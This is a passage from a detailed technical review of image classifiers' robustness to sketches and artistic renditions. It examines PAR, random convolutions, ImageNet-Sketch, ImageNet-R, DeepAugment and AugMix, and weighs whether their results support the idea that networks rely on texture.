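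Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The patch classifier's accuracy fell from about 20% to 15%, compared with 10% for guessing, so PAR weakened the local information without removing it. The average accuracy of the full network, a ResNet-50, rose from 63.9% to 66.3% on four versions of the test images with altered colours or textures.

### What the penalty changed on sketches

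To test PAR on ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it with PAR for five more passes through the same photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on the sketches was 13.06%, compared with 12.04% for the original AlexNet. They don't report the effect of five more passes of ordinary training, so some of this small gain may have come from the extra training.

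Other results suggest that the penalty on local patches was not especially important. HEX, an earlier method that discourages the use of texture statistics, reached 12.92%. Applying PAR to larger patches or to the second layer slightly reduced its accuracy, to 12.73% and 12.66%, although both changes might have been expected to help because an 11-pixel patch is too small to contain much of a dog's coat. Adding an augmentation to PAR raised accuracy to 14.94%, a bigger improvement than PAR made by itself. Wang and colleagues seem to have used the same augmentation they describe in another experiment, where parts of the training images are turned grey. If so, the result resembles that of Hermann and colleagues, who found that colour distortion accounted for most of their gain on sketches.

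The two networks differed by about one point in accuracy, but they differed more in which sketches they got right. Both classified 5,025 images correctly. AlexNet alone was right on another 1,098, and the PAR network alone on another 1,617, so the PAR network missed about 18% of the images AlexNet got right. Two networks trained in the same way from different starting weights would also disagree on some images, and without such a comparison it is unclear how much of the disagreement PAR caused.

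Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in these disagreements. AlexNet classified several sketches of stethoscopes as hooks, while the PAR network got them right, in one case with 66% confidence. AlexNet also mistook tricycles for safety pins and Afghan hounds for mops. The researchers conjecture that AlexNet responded to one part of each drawing, such as the curve of the stethoscope's tube or the frame under the tricycle's seat. AlexNet recognised three keyboards that the PAR network mistook for crossword puzzles, two of which had missing keys.

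These examples illustrate the idea behind PAR, but they are weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues chose classes in which one network repeatedly made the same mistake, and they did not test their explanation, for instance by erasing the tube and checking whether the network still predicted "hook". The examples also fit the texture account poorly. A curved tube and a bent frame are local shapes, and only the mistake involving the hound's mop-like fur looks like a confusion of textures. A network that relies on small parts can misclassify a drawing without confusing textures.

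### Random convolutions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach to texture in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. Instead of penalising the network's features, they scrambled the textures and colours of the training photographs:

1. Choose a grid size at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels across.
2. Fill the grid with random weights.
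3. Slide it over the photograph to produce a new three-colour image.
4. Train on the new image with the original label, and choose new weights the next time.

With a grid one pixel across, each new colour value is a random weighted sum of the old red, green and blue values, so a green frog on brown mud might become a purple frog on orange mud. Larger grids also mix neighbouring pixels, which distorts fine patterns. Shapes larger than the grid mostly survive because the same weights apply across the whole image. Two similar patches of the frog's skin produce similar outputs, while skin and mud usually produce different ones, so the boundary between them stays visible.

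The main version left about half of the training images unaltered. In another version, Xu and colleagues blended each altered image with the original in random proportions. Both versions applied a consistency penalty when the network's predictions differed across three altered copies of the same photograph, which discouraged it from using whatever the random weights had changed.

AlexNet's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 10.28% to 18.09% with the main version of random convolutions and to 16.91% with the blended version. An AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 17.62%. The comparison is not exact, because the Stylized-ImageNet network started from weights already trained on photographs, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Still, random convolutions use no paintings, so a similar gain on sketches evidently does not require imitating any artist's style.

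The shape-bias results give less support to the texture account. The standard AlexNet had a shape bias of 25.36%, compared with 48.24% for the main version and 54.85% for the blended one. Both versions improved on the standard network in shape bias and accuracy, but the blended version was less accurate on sketches than the main one despite its higher shape bias.

Random convolutions change colour as well as texture, so Xu and colleagues compared them with simpler alterations on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested it on the sketches. The table gives averages over five runs.

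| Change to training | Accuracy on PACS sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Copies filtered to emphasise edges | 55.4% |
| PAR | 55.8% |
| Greyscale | 60.1% |
| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 62.4% |
| Random convolutions | 68.5% |
| Random convolutions, blended | 69.7% |
| Random convolutions, blended, with consistency penalty | 72.0% |

Altering brightness and colour produced about half the gain of random convolutions used without the consistency penalty. The rest probably came from scrambling local patterns, which supports the claim that reliance on texture causes some errors on sketches. But this scrambling made the network worse at recognising photographs. When Xu and colleagues held out the photographs for testing instead, the method in the last row lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 81.8%.

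The table also shows a smaller gain from PAR than Wang and colleagues had reported. Their figures for PACS sketches were 62.6% with PAR and 54% for an AlexNet from earlier work. When Xu and colleagues implemented PAR themselves, accuracy rose by only half a point, far less than it varied between runs of the standard network. When they ran the original code for the best-performing variant, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.9%. Much of the advantage first reported therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

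The dataset's GitHub page, *ImageNet Sketch*, lists another method that suppresses texture. Anisotropic diffusion, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges sharp, gave a ResNet-50 24.49% accuracy, only about two points above the standard ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues, though different groups trained the two networks. The highest score on the page is 30.9%, from Hermann and colleagues' augmentations. Models trained on web images have since done far better.

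### What a failure on a sketch can show

A sketch removes colour, most texture and often shading and background, and it may also simplify the outline, so researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer which change caused it.

Some sketches may not contain enough information to identify the class. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022) faced this problem in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, where they built a different test set from ImageNet's classes and existing collections of drawings. They merged classes that people would draw the same way, including African and Indian elephants, black bears and polar bears, and 121 classes of dog. This left 690 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

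ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes separate. If the drawings contained nothing to distinguish the merged classes, even a classifier that recognised shapes perfectly could get only one class right in each merged group, for an overall accuracy of about 69%. The true limit is probably higher, because a careful drawing can show a spaniel's ears or a dalmatian's spots. But low accuracy on these 1,000 classes still exaggerates how often a network fails to recognise a drawing of a dog as a dog.

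Human results would help show whether errors on ImageNet-Sketch come from poor networks or from drawings that contain too little information. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested people on images from the dataset, using the same brief display and 16 broad categories as in the cue-conflict experiment. They note that we can no longer assume people are nearly perfect on such difficult test sets. Participants did not have to tell dog breeds apart, so their results are not a human benchmark for the full 1,000-class task.

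*SketchTransfer* (Lamb, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) also tested whether drawings contain enough information, by training networks on sketches that volunteers had made in at most 20 seconds. A network trained on labelled sketches classified 87% of new ones correctly across nine classes. The best network trained on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches reached only 59%. Most of these drawings therefore contained enough information, but networks had trouble applying what they had learned from photographs. Networks trained only on photographs did best on sketches of planes, trucks and ships, while adding unlabelled sketches helped most with animals. Baker and colleagues similarly found that shape influences a network's answers more for man-made objects than for animals.

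Efthymiadis and colleagues found more direct evidence that unfamiliar drawings cause errors even when texture is not the problem. They used algorithms to turn photographs into edge drawings and trained networks on these instead of the photographs. On 125 classes of sketches from Sketchy, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 49.7%. Removing texture may have forced the networks to learn shape, but accuracy also depended heavily on how the edges looked. With thick grey edges, it was only 5.9%, lower than after training on photographs. Thinning the edges, with no other change, raised it to 40.2%.

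Thick and thin edges trace much the same contours, and neither preserves the original colours or surfaces. The difference in accuracy must therefore come largely from how closely the training lines resemble those in the sketches. A training method can likewise improve accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by making line drawings more familiar, even if the network still relies on texture to classify photographs.

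## How ImageNet-R was assembled and what it measures

To test whether classifiers trained on photographs could still recognise objects in other styles, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, in styles from graffiti to origami. ImageNet-R is harder to imitate in training than ImageNet-Sketch because its styles go far beyond line drawings.

### Collecting the renditions

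Most of the images came from Flickr. The researchers searched for a class name together with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other styles included paintings, embroidery, sculptures, tattoos, plush objects, toys and video games, along with vaguer terms such as "art", "pattern" and "graphics".

Workers on Mechanical Turk then selected the images that showed a rendition of the class. They used a modified version of the interface for ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet's validation set. Graduate students checked the remaining images and removed any that had a wrong label or showed objects from more than one class.

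The workers only had to confirm that an image showed a given class, which is easier than naming an unfamiliar drawing. They probably rejected the most abstract renditions because nobody could confirm what those showed. ImageNet-R therefore consists mostly of images that people can match to the right class when they are told what to look for.

TensorFlow's catalogue describes another step, in which the researchers kept only the images that ResNet-50 misclassified. This must be a mistake, because ResNet-50 classifies about 36% of ImageNet-R correctly. The description fits ImageNet-A, an earlier set of difficult photographs from some of the same researchers, on which ResNet-50's accuracy is 2.2%. Selecting ImageNet-R's images this way would have guaranteed a high error for ResNet-50 and made comparisons with other networks unfair.

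### Why it has only 200 classes

Some objects appear in art far more often than others. Hendrycks and colleagues found renditions of strawberries easier to obtain than those of radiators. Leaving out near-identical breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers reduced wrong labels. The researchers also wanted a network's mistakes to be obvious, such as calling a strawberry a violin.

The final list only partly achieves this, since 31 of its 200 classes are still kinds of dog. They include toy poodles and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, and a drawing or plush toy may not show how big the dog is. Whippets and Italian greyhounds are hard to tell apart for much the same reason.

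Confusion between dog breeds cannot explain most of the errors, however. If dogs make up about the same share of ImageNet-R's images as of its classes, roughly 15%, then getting the breed wrong in every dog image would add only about 15 percentage points to a network's error rate, far less than ResNet-50's 63.9%.

### Scoring a 1,000-class network on 200 classes

ImageNet-R covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. To test an ImageNet-1K network on it, researchers discard the network's scores for the other 800 classes and take the class with the highest remaining score as the prediction. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes applying the same restriction to ImageNet-200, the ordinary validation photographs for the same 200 classes.

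Restricting the network's answers to the 200 classes makes the test easier. Suppose a network shown a drawing of a husky gives its highest score to "malamute", a similar dog outside the 200 classes, and its next highest to "husky". The answer counts as correct. ImageNet-1K also has classes for teddy bears and comic books. A network choosing among all 1,000 classes could reasonably label a plush panda a teddy bear, or a cartoon lion a comic book, and still be marked wrong.

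This choice has a large effect on the results. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 58.7% error for ResNet-152 on ImageNet-R, or 41.3% accuracy. *Beyond calibration* (2022) reports 27.8% accuracy for the same network, apparently with all 1,000 classes available. The network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 78.3% in both cases, so the scoring rule probably explains most of the difference.

The scoring rule also makes ImageNet-R look easier relative to ImageNet-Sketch than it is. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 22.4% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly with 1,000 possible answers. *Beyond calibration* reports an accuracy not much higher, 25.9%, for a wider ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R.

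Even with the right scoring rule, comparing accuracy on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-R is not a controlled experiment, because the photographs and renditions show different objects, often in different poses and settings. A cue-conflict image, by contrast, starts from a particular photograph and changes its texture.

### The overlap with ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two benchmarks are not independent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored copies, all-black images and the entire "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. They don't explain what went wrong, though a search for pirates could easily have returned drawings of people. The manual cleaning of ImageNet-Sketch evidently missed a problem that affected a whole class.

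ImageNet-R's creators don't report how many drawings they reused from ImageNet-Sketch, but the maximum is about 10,000, a third of ImageNet-R. ImageNet-Sketch has approximately 50 drawings per class, according to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), and ImageNet-R covers 200 classes. The true number must be lower because of the exclusions.

Suppose a quarter of the images in ImageNet-R are drawings reused from ImageNet-Sketch. A method that raises accuracy on those drawings by 8 points, and changes nothing else, will raise accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2 points. An improvement on both benchmarks is then partly the same improvement counted twice. Researchers could avoid this by scoring ImageNet-R without the reused drawings, but the two benchmarks would still test related abilities, since sketches are one kind of rendition. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*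 (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R for this reason.

### Wrong labels and human accuracy

ImageNet-R's labels were checked in two rounds, so they should be more reliable than ImageNet-Sketch's, but neither dataset seems to have been independently audited. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They argue that the problems carry over to test sets derived from ImageNet, including ImageNet-R. Because ImageNet-R's photographs and artworks are new, it inherits classes with unclear or overlapping definitions but not wrong labels for particular images.

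Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun or a toy, and they introduced a special "rendition" mark for such cases. ImageNet-R counts a toy revolver as a revolver. A network that has learned to separate real objects from replicas can therefore lose points even if it recognises what the toy represents.

Inspecting only the images that networks get wrong leads to an overestimate of the number of wrong labels, because a wrong label makes even a good classifier appear to fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's validation photographs. About 11% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of those on images that 66 different classifiers all got wrong.

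The closest thing to an audit of sketch labels comes from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that CLIP, a network trained on images and text from the web, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. The collection draws on several test sets and includes sketches and renditions. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 34% of the sketches they could decide on to be mislabeled. The sample was small, and because it included only images that CLIP had misclassified, the rate for ImageNet-R as a whole is almost certainly much lower.

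Label errors at that rate would not fully explain ResNet-50's failures on renditions. If 34% of ImageNet-R's labels were wrong and ResNet-50 were marked wrong on every one of those images, its error on the correctly labelled images would still be about 45%, nearly six times its error on ordinary photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not report human accuracy on ImageNet-R. The annotators' agreement with the labels cannot substitute for it, because they saw the class name first and the researchers removed the images that failed the check. A fair test would ask people to choose among the 200 classes for images they had not seen. Without one, nobody knows how much of the remaining error a network could avoid if it recognized the images as well as people do.

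### Larger networks and attention modules

The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies renditions about eight times as often as photographs. The table shows how this changes with larger networks, added attention modules and adversarial training. All figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and errors are top-1. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups.

| Network | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap (points) |
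|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 + CBAM | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1% | 60.7% | 53.6 |
| ResNet-101 + SE | 6.7% | 61.0% | 54.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-152 + SE | 6.6% | 60.0% | 53.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 6.8% | 58.0% | 51.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) + SE | 5.9% | 59.6% | 53.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

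ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-50, and its error on renditions is 5.2 points lower. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger networks are less biased towards texture. This is only one possible explanation, because they did not measure shape bias. Hermann and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to have a higher shape bias, which gives this explanation some support, but a larger network may also learn more of every other kind of useful feature.

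The smaller gap also does not show that larger networks have effective robustness, since a larger network can make fewer errors on renditions just by being more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, following the same trend as standard models.

The attention modules give a different result. A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module averages each channel over the whole image, then uses these averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. CBAM does something similar and also gives more weight to some positions than others. Both let distant parts of an image affect each other, which might seem useful for recognising global shape.

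In every comparison, the module lowered error on ordinary photographs. On renditions, CBAM lowered error by 0.7 points, while SE raised it by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The smallest differences could come from chance variation between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ResNeXt result, where SE lowered error by 0.9 points on photographs but raised it by 1.6 points on renditions.

This is weak evidence against the idea that networks fail on renditions because they don't use global shape. An SE module uses averages that measure how much of a pattern is present, but not where it is, so it may help a network use texture as much as shape. But the results show that combining information across the image isn't enough to make a network recognise renditions.

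### How adversarial training narrows the gap

Adversarial training is meant to stop tiny changes to an image from making a network misclassify it. During training, an algorithm searches for such changes to each photograph, and the network learns to classify the altered photograph correctly. In this case, the algorithm could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training produces the smallest gap in the table, but the adversarially trained network makes more mistakes than the standard ResNet-50 on both photographs and renditions. Its error is 17.2 points higher on photographs and only 4.7 points higher on renditions, which narrows the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 narrows the gap only to 51.9 points.

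The standard network would be the better choice for recognising drawings. By contrast, a network trained with a combination of augmentations has a slightly wider gap of 45.2 points but misclassifies only 53.2% of renditions.

The adversarially trained network may still be more robust than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is 53.8%, close to the 56.5% that *Beyond calibration* gives for AlexNet. AlexNet, scored on all 1,000 classes, recognised fewer than half as many renditions as ResNet-152, while the adversarially trained network, scored on 200 classes, recognised about three quarters as many. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ, but it suggests positive effective robustness along with negative relative robustness.

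### What renditions change besides texture

Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, writes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that ImageNet-R "emphasizes shape over texture". If this were true of every image, ImageNet-R would come close to testing the texture account directly. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that renditions have different textures and local image statistics from ImageNet's photographs. Basart's stronger claim holds for some kinds of rendition but not others.

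A realistic bronze sculpture of a lion fits the texture-versus-shape account well. It keeps the lion's proportions but replaces fur with metal, much like the glass figurines that Baker and colleagues used. It also removes the lion's colour, so even here texture isn't the only cue that changes.

A realistic oil painting of a tiger can closely match a photograph in its stripes, colours, shading and proportions, and a good painter will imitate the fur as well. Visible brushstrokes, however, alter the finest details. Missing texture plausibly explains a network's failure on such a painting only if the network depends on those details and not on the larger pattern of stripes.

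A plush toy can preserve an animal's texture better than its shape. A plush panda has soft black-and-white fur, but its head may be too large, its legs too short and its eyes made of plastic. A plush lobster, however, replaces the hard shell with fabric and usually simplifies the claws. The effect of a style therefore depends on the object as well as the material.

Cartoons often change both texture and shape. A cartoon hippopotamus might stand on two legs, wear a shirt and have a smooth purple body, which removes the animal's texture and alters its global shape and many of its local contours. People can still recognise it from a few exaggerated features, such as the broad snout, so their success does not show that the cartoon has preserved the animal's overall shape. Giving it realistic skin might not help a network that had learned the proportions of real hippopotamuses.

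An origami flamingo has flat paper in place of feathers. It may keep the outline of the long neck and thin legs but lose the beak and eyes, so its global shape can remain recognisable after most of the local shape has gone. A network that depends on eyes and beaks would fail on this image even if it did not use texture.

A tattoo of a goldfish can preserve the fish's outline, but the skin's texture shows through the ink, and the curve of an arm may bend the drawing. The image also contains the arm, perhaps with a hand or a sleeve. Fingers helped networks identify a tench in Brendel and Bethge's experiment, so these additions could mislead a network classifying the tattoo.

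A toy fire engine can have much the same shape and texture as a real one, including the smooth, shiny red surface, but it may sit on a carpet instead of a road. A network that had learned to associate fire engines with streets could misclassify the toy because of its background.

ImageNet-R's overall error rate combines all these cases, so it cannot show how often missing texture causes a failure. Error rates for each style would help, because if the texture account is right, classifiers should make more errors on bronze sculptures of animals than on realistic paintings. The images have style labels, but Hendrycks and colleagues report only overall results.

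*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) grouped ImageNet-R images by the similarity of their features in various networks, then compared the groups with the object and style labels. Groups that matched the objects well generally matched the styles poorly, and vice versa. In some networks, then, an embroidered goldfish is more likely to be grouped with other embroidery than with other goldfish.

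*Beyond calibration* comes closest to comparing error across styles. It groups a network's answers by confidence and, at each level, compares the share of correct answers for one style with the share for all images. Sketches, images labelled "art" and images from DeviantArt, a website for artists, did better than average, while embroidery, cartoons and tattoos did worse. This comparison doesn't measure overall accuracy, because a style the network often got wrong could still score well if the network's confidence was suitably low.

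The ranking gives the texture account mixed support. Classifiers do better than average on sketches, which lack most texture, and this fits poorly with the idea that missing texture is the main problem. Embroidery and tattoos add the textures of thread and skin, which suggests that misleading texture may do more harm than missing texture. Cartoons often distort shape, so their poor result could have little to do with texture.

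## DeepAugment and its effect on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R together with DeepAugment, an augmentation that uses a neural network to distort training photographs. DeepAugment adds no drawings or paintings to the training data, so any improvement on ImageNet-R has to come from the altered photographs. They compared DeepAugment with several other augmentations and took the results as support for the texture account.

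### How DeepAugment distorts a photograph

An image-to-image network takes in a picture and produces another picture. DeepAugment uses two such networks that other researchers had already trained. CAE compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it, while EDSR turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. Normally the output of either network looks much like the input. DeepAugment damages the network at random, which distorts the output:

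1. Load the network's trained weights.
2. Choose some distortions at random and apply them to the weights, for example by setting weights to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them (swapping rows and columns).
3. Pass a photograph through the network. At several layers, change the outputs at random as well, for example by negating some of them, flipping them or applying an extra convolution.
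4. Save the resulting picture with the photograph's original label.
5. Move on to the next photograph. With a probability of 5%, go back to step 1 first. Otherwise keep the damaged weights, but choose new changes for the layer outputs.

One set of damaged weights therefore serves about 20 photographs on average.

Suppose the photograph shows a pink flamingo in front of green reeds, and the network is CAE. If step 2 sets some weights to zero, the fine detail of the feathers may disappear, because the patterns those weights detected no longer contribute to the output. If it reverses the sign of other weights, the bird may come out blue. Negating some of the layer outputs in step 3 might then add blotches. But convolutions combine only nearby positions, so the curve of the neck usually stays where it was. A person would probably still call the picture a flamingo, and DeepAugment keeps that label.

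The same photograph also goes through a damaged EDSR, which gives a second distorted copy. The classifier then trains on the original photographs and both sets of copies, about 3.8 million images. Photographs that pass through the damaged network together all receive the same distortion. Processing them one at a time gives more variety but is too slow to do during training, so Hendrycks and colleagues made the copies in advance. They report that they did not choose the distortions carefully, so other random changes might work as well.

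### Noise2Net

A variant called Noise2Net tests whether the image-to-image network needs any training at all. It replaces CAE and EDSR with a small network whose weights are random. The network has four blocks, each of which computes

Block(x) = x + ε · f(x)

where x is the image, f is a group of random convolutions, and ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75 that sets the strength of the distortion. If a pixel has the value 0.6, f gives 0.2 at that position and ε is 0.5, the new value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. Because each block adds its distortion to the image instead of replacing it, much of the original picture survives.

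Noise2Net resembles the random convolutions of Xu and colleagues but applies several layers of them. It is fast enough to run during training and gives every photograph in a batch its own random weights. The classifier therefore trains on a new distortion each time a photograph is used, whereas the distorted copies made with CAE and EDSR stay the same.

### AugMix

AugMix needs no image-to-image network. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, designed it to make classifiers more robust to damage such as noise and blur. It uses simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways, posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarising it (inverting the bright pixels). Applying many of these in a row can make an image unrecognisable, so AugMix applies at most three in a row and blends the results:

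x_augmix = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Here x is the original photograph, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three altered copies, each made with a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% x, 30% x₁, 18% x₂ and 12% x₃. If one chain shifts a flamingo and another rotates it, the final image shows a sharp flamingo with faint, displaced copies.

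AugMix also changes what the network learns from these images. For each photograph, the network makes predictions for the original and for two AugMix versions, and training minimises

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

The first term is the ordinary loss for the original photograph, with prediction p and correct class y. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree, and λ sets its weight. The divergence is the mean distance of the three sets of probabilities from their average, so it is zero when all three agree. If the network gives "flamingo" a probability of 90% for the original, 60% for one version and 30% for the other, the divergence is about 0.14, counting all other classes as one. The network can lower it by making predictions that don't depend on whatever AugMix changed.

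Both parts of the method help. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network on small photographs with artificial damage. Its error was 26.9% after standard training, 17.0% after training with a single random chain per image, 13.1% with several chains blended, and 11.2% with the consistency term added as well.

### Errors on ImageNet-R

The table gives top-1 errors for ResNet-50. Speckle noise is a simple augmentation that makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker in proportion to its value. Geirhos and colleagues trained the style-transfer network on stylised and ordinary images together.

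| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

DeepAugment has the lowest error of any single method, but its lead over style transfer is only 0.7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how much the error varies between training runs, so the order of the three middle methods is uncertain. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix is clearly better than using either alone. Together they lower the standard network's error by 10.7 points, close to the 11.1-point sum of their separate gains.

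Better accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot explain this improvement. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 trained with the combined augmentations has an error rate of 24.2%, slightly worse than the standard network's 23.9%. ResNet-152 has a lower error rate on these photographs, 21.7%, but misclassifies 58.7% of renditions. The combined augmentations therefore give ResNet-50 effective robustness to renditions without the extra training data that had helped in Taori and colleagues' tests.

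DeepAugment and AugMix also help larger networks. A ResNeXt-101 with 88 million weights misclassified 57.5% of renditions after standard training and 47.9% after training with both augmentations. This reduction of 9.6 points is almost as large as ResNet-50's.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of DeepAugment separately:

| Source of the distorted images | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error |
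|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 7.9% | 60.3% |
| CAE | 7.6% | 58.5% |
| EDSR and CAE (standard DeepAugment) | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| Noise2Net | 7.2% | 57.6% |
| All three | 7.4% | 56.0% |

(They print a gap of 55.1 points for EDSR, but the errors in the same row give 52.4.)

Noise2Net does as well as CAE and EDSR together, so the distortions do not need to come from a network trained on images. Variety seems to matter more, since using all three sources gives the lowest error. However, Noise2Net also makes new distortions throughout training, and nobody has shown how the three would compare if they all used fixed copies of the distorted images.

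More training could also explain the gains. A single pass through the DeepAugment data covers three times as many images as a pass through ImageNet, and the AugMix network trained for 180 passes, twice the usual number. Results for PixMix, a later augmentation, suggest that longer training matters little here. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports that doubling PixMix training from 90 to 180 passes raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 39.9% to only 40.3%.

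### The inference from augmentation to texture

Hendrycks and colleagues take these results as support for the texture account. Standard networks fail on renditions, which have unusual textures, and varied augmentation, "which often distorts textures", recovers some of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the augmentation probably works by making networks less biased towards texture. The same augmentations hardly helped with photographs of shops in another country, which they see as a sign that robustness involves more than texture.

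The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the texture bias of any of these networks, and the augmentations change more than texture. The flamingo that comes out of a damaged CAE is the wrong colour and may have blotches, so a network trained on such images learns to tolerate those changes as well as missing feathers.

AugMix is the hardest case for this inference. Some of its operations, such as rotating or shifting a photograph, leave the texture of a bird's feathers almost intact, and blending in the original restores some of what the other operations removed. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method preserves much of an image's "local statistics", which are roughly what style transfer is meant to destroy. Yet AugMix lowered error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, nearly as much as the 5.4 points for style transfer.

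The unfamiliarity account can explain AugMix's success without referring to texture. AugMix's posterising turns smooth shading into flat areas of colour, as in many cartoons and prints. Its solarising produces colours that are rare in photographs but common in artworks. AugMix may make renditions more familiar to the classifier even though its training images include no renditions.

Even the best augmented ResNet-50 misclassifies more than half of ImageNet-R, and its augmentations close less than a fifth of the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions. Whatever the augmentations changed in the model therefore doesn't explain most of its failures. The texture account could still be right, because the augmentations may have removed only part of the model's reliance on texture.

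### Measured shape bias

Other researchers later measured what Hendrycks and colleagues had inferred. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compares 48 versions of ResNet-50, including the released AugMix and DeepAugment networks, on the cue-conflict images and on ImageNet-R. None of the 48 was trained on images from outside ImageNet. The table also includes four other augmentations: PRIME, which applies random filters, warps and colour changes; PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures; NoisyMix, which injects noise and mixes training examples; and, in the last row, training on noisy photographs. The errors differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers measured them again.

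| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 59.0% |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| PixMix | 26% | 78.1% | 59.7% |
| PRIME | 32% | 76.9% | 57.8% |
| NoisyMix | 32% | 77.1% | 54.2% |
| Noisy photographs | 51% | 67.2% | 63.4% |

The first four rows support the inference. AugMix and DeepAugment each raise shape bias, and the error on ImageNet-R falls as shape bias rises. When the two are combined, their gains in shape bias add up much as their gains in accuracy do. AugMix evidently makes a network favour shape more often, although it was not designed to.

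The remaining rows fit less well, because networks with almost the same shape bias can perform very differently on ImageNet-R. NoisyMix has almost the same shape bias as AugMix, but its error rate on renditions is 4.7 points lower and within about a point of that of DeepAugment and AugMix combined. The network trained on noisy photographs has almost the same shape bias as that combination, but its error rate on renditions is about 10 points higher, no better than the standard network's. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is also much lower, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

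None of the later augmentations in the comparison improved on DeepAugment and AugMix together, which had the lowest ImageNet-R error of all 48 networks.

Part of AugMix's effect on shape bias may come from its consistency term rather than from the altered images. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) reports that training ResNet-50 with a consistency term tended to raise its shape bias whatever the augmentation. Random style transfer gave the highest shape bias of the augmentations tested.

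The researchers who compared the 48 networks also filtered photographs so that only coarse or only fine detail remained, and measured each network's accuracy on them as a share of its ordinary accuracy. With only coarse detail, this share was 63% for the standard network and 84% for the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, as one would expect if the augmented network depends less on texture. With only fine detail, the share rose from about 1% to 9%, and some of the images that the augmented network classified correctly look like noise to a person. One might not expect the rise with fine detail if the augmentations worked mainly by moving a network from texture to shape, since much texture lies in fine detail.

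This suggests that the augmentations made the network better at coping with missing information in general. It does not show that the network came to use texture more, because fine detail includes sharp edges as well as fur and feathers.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

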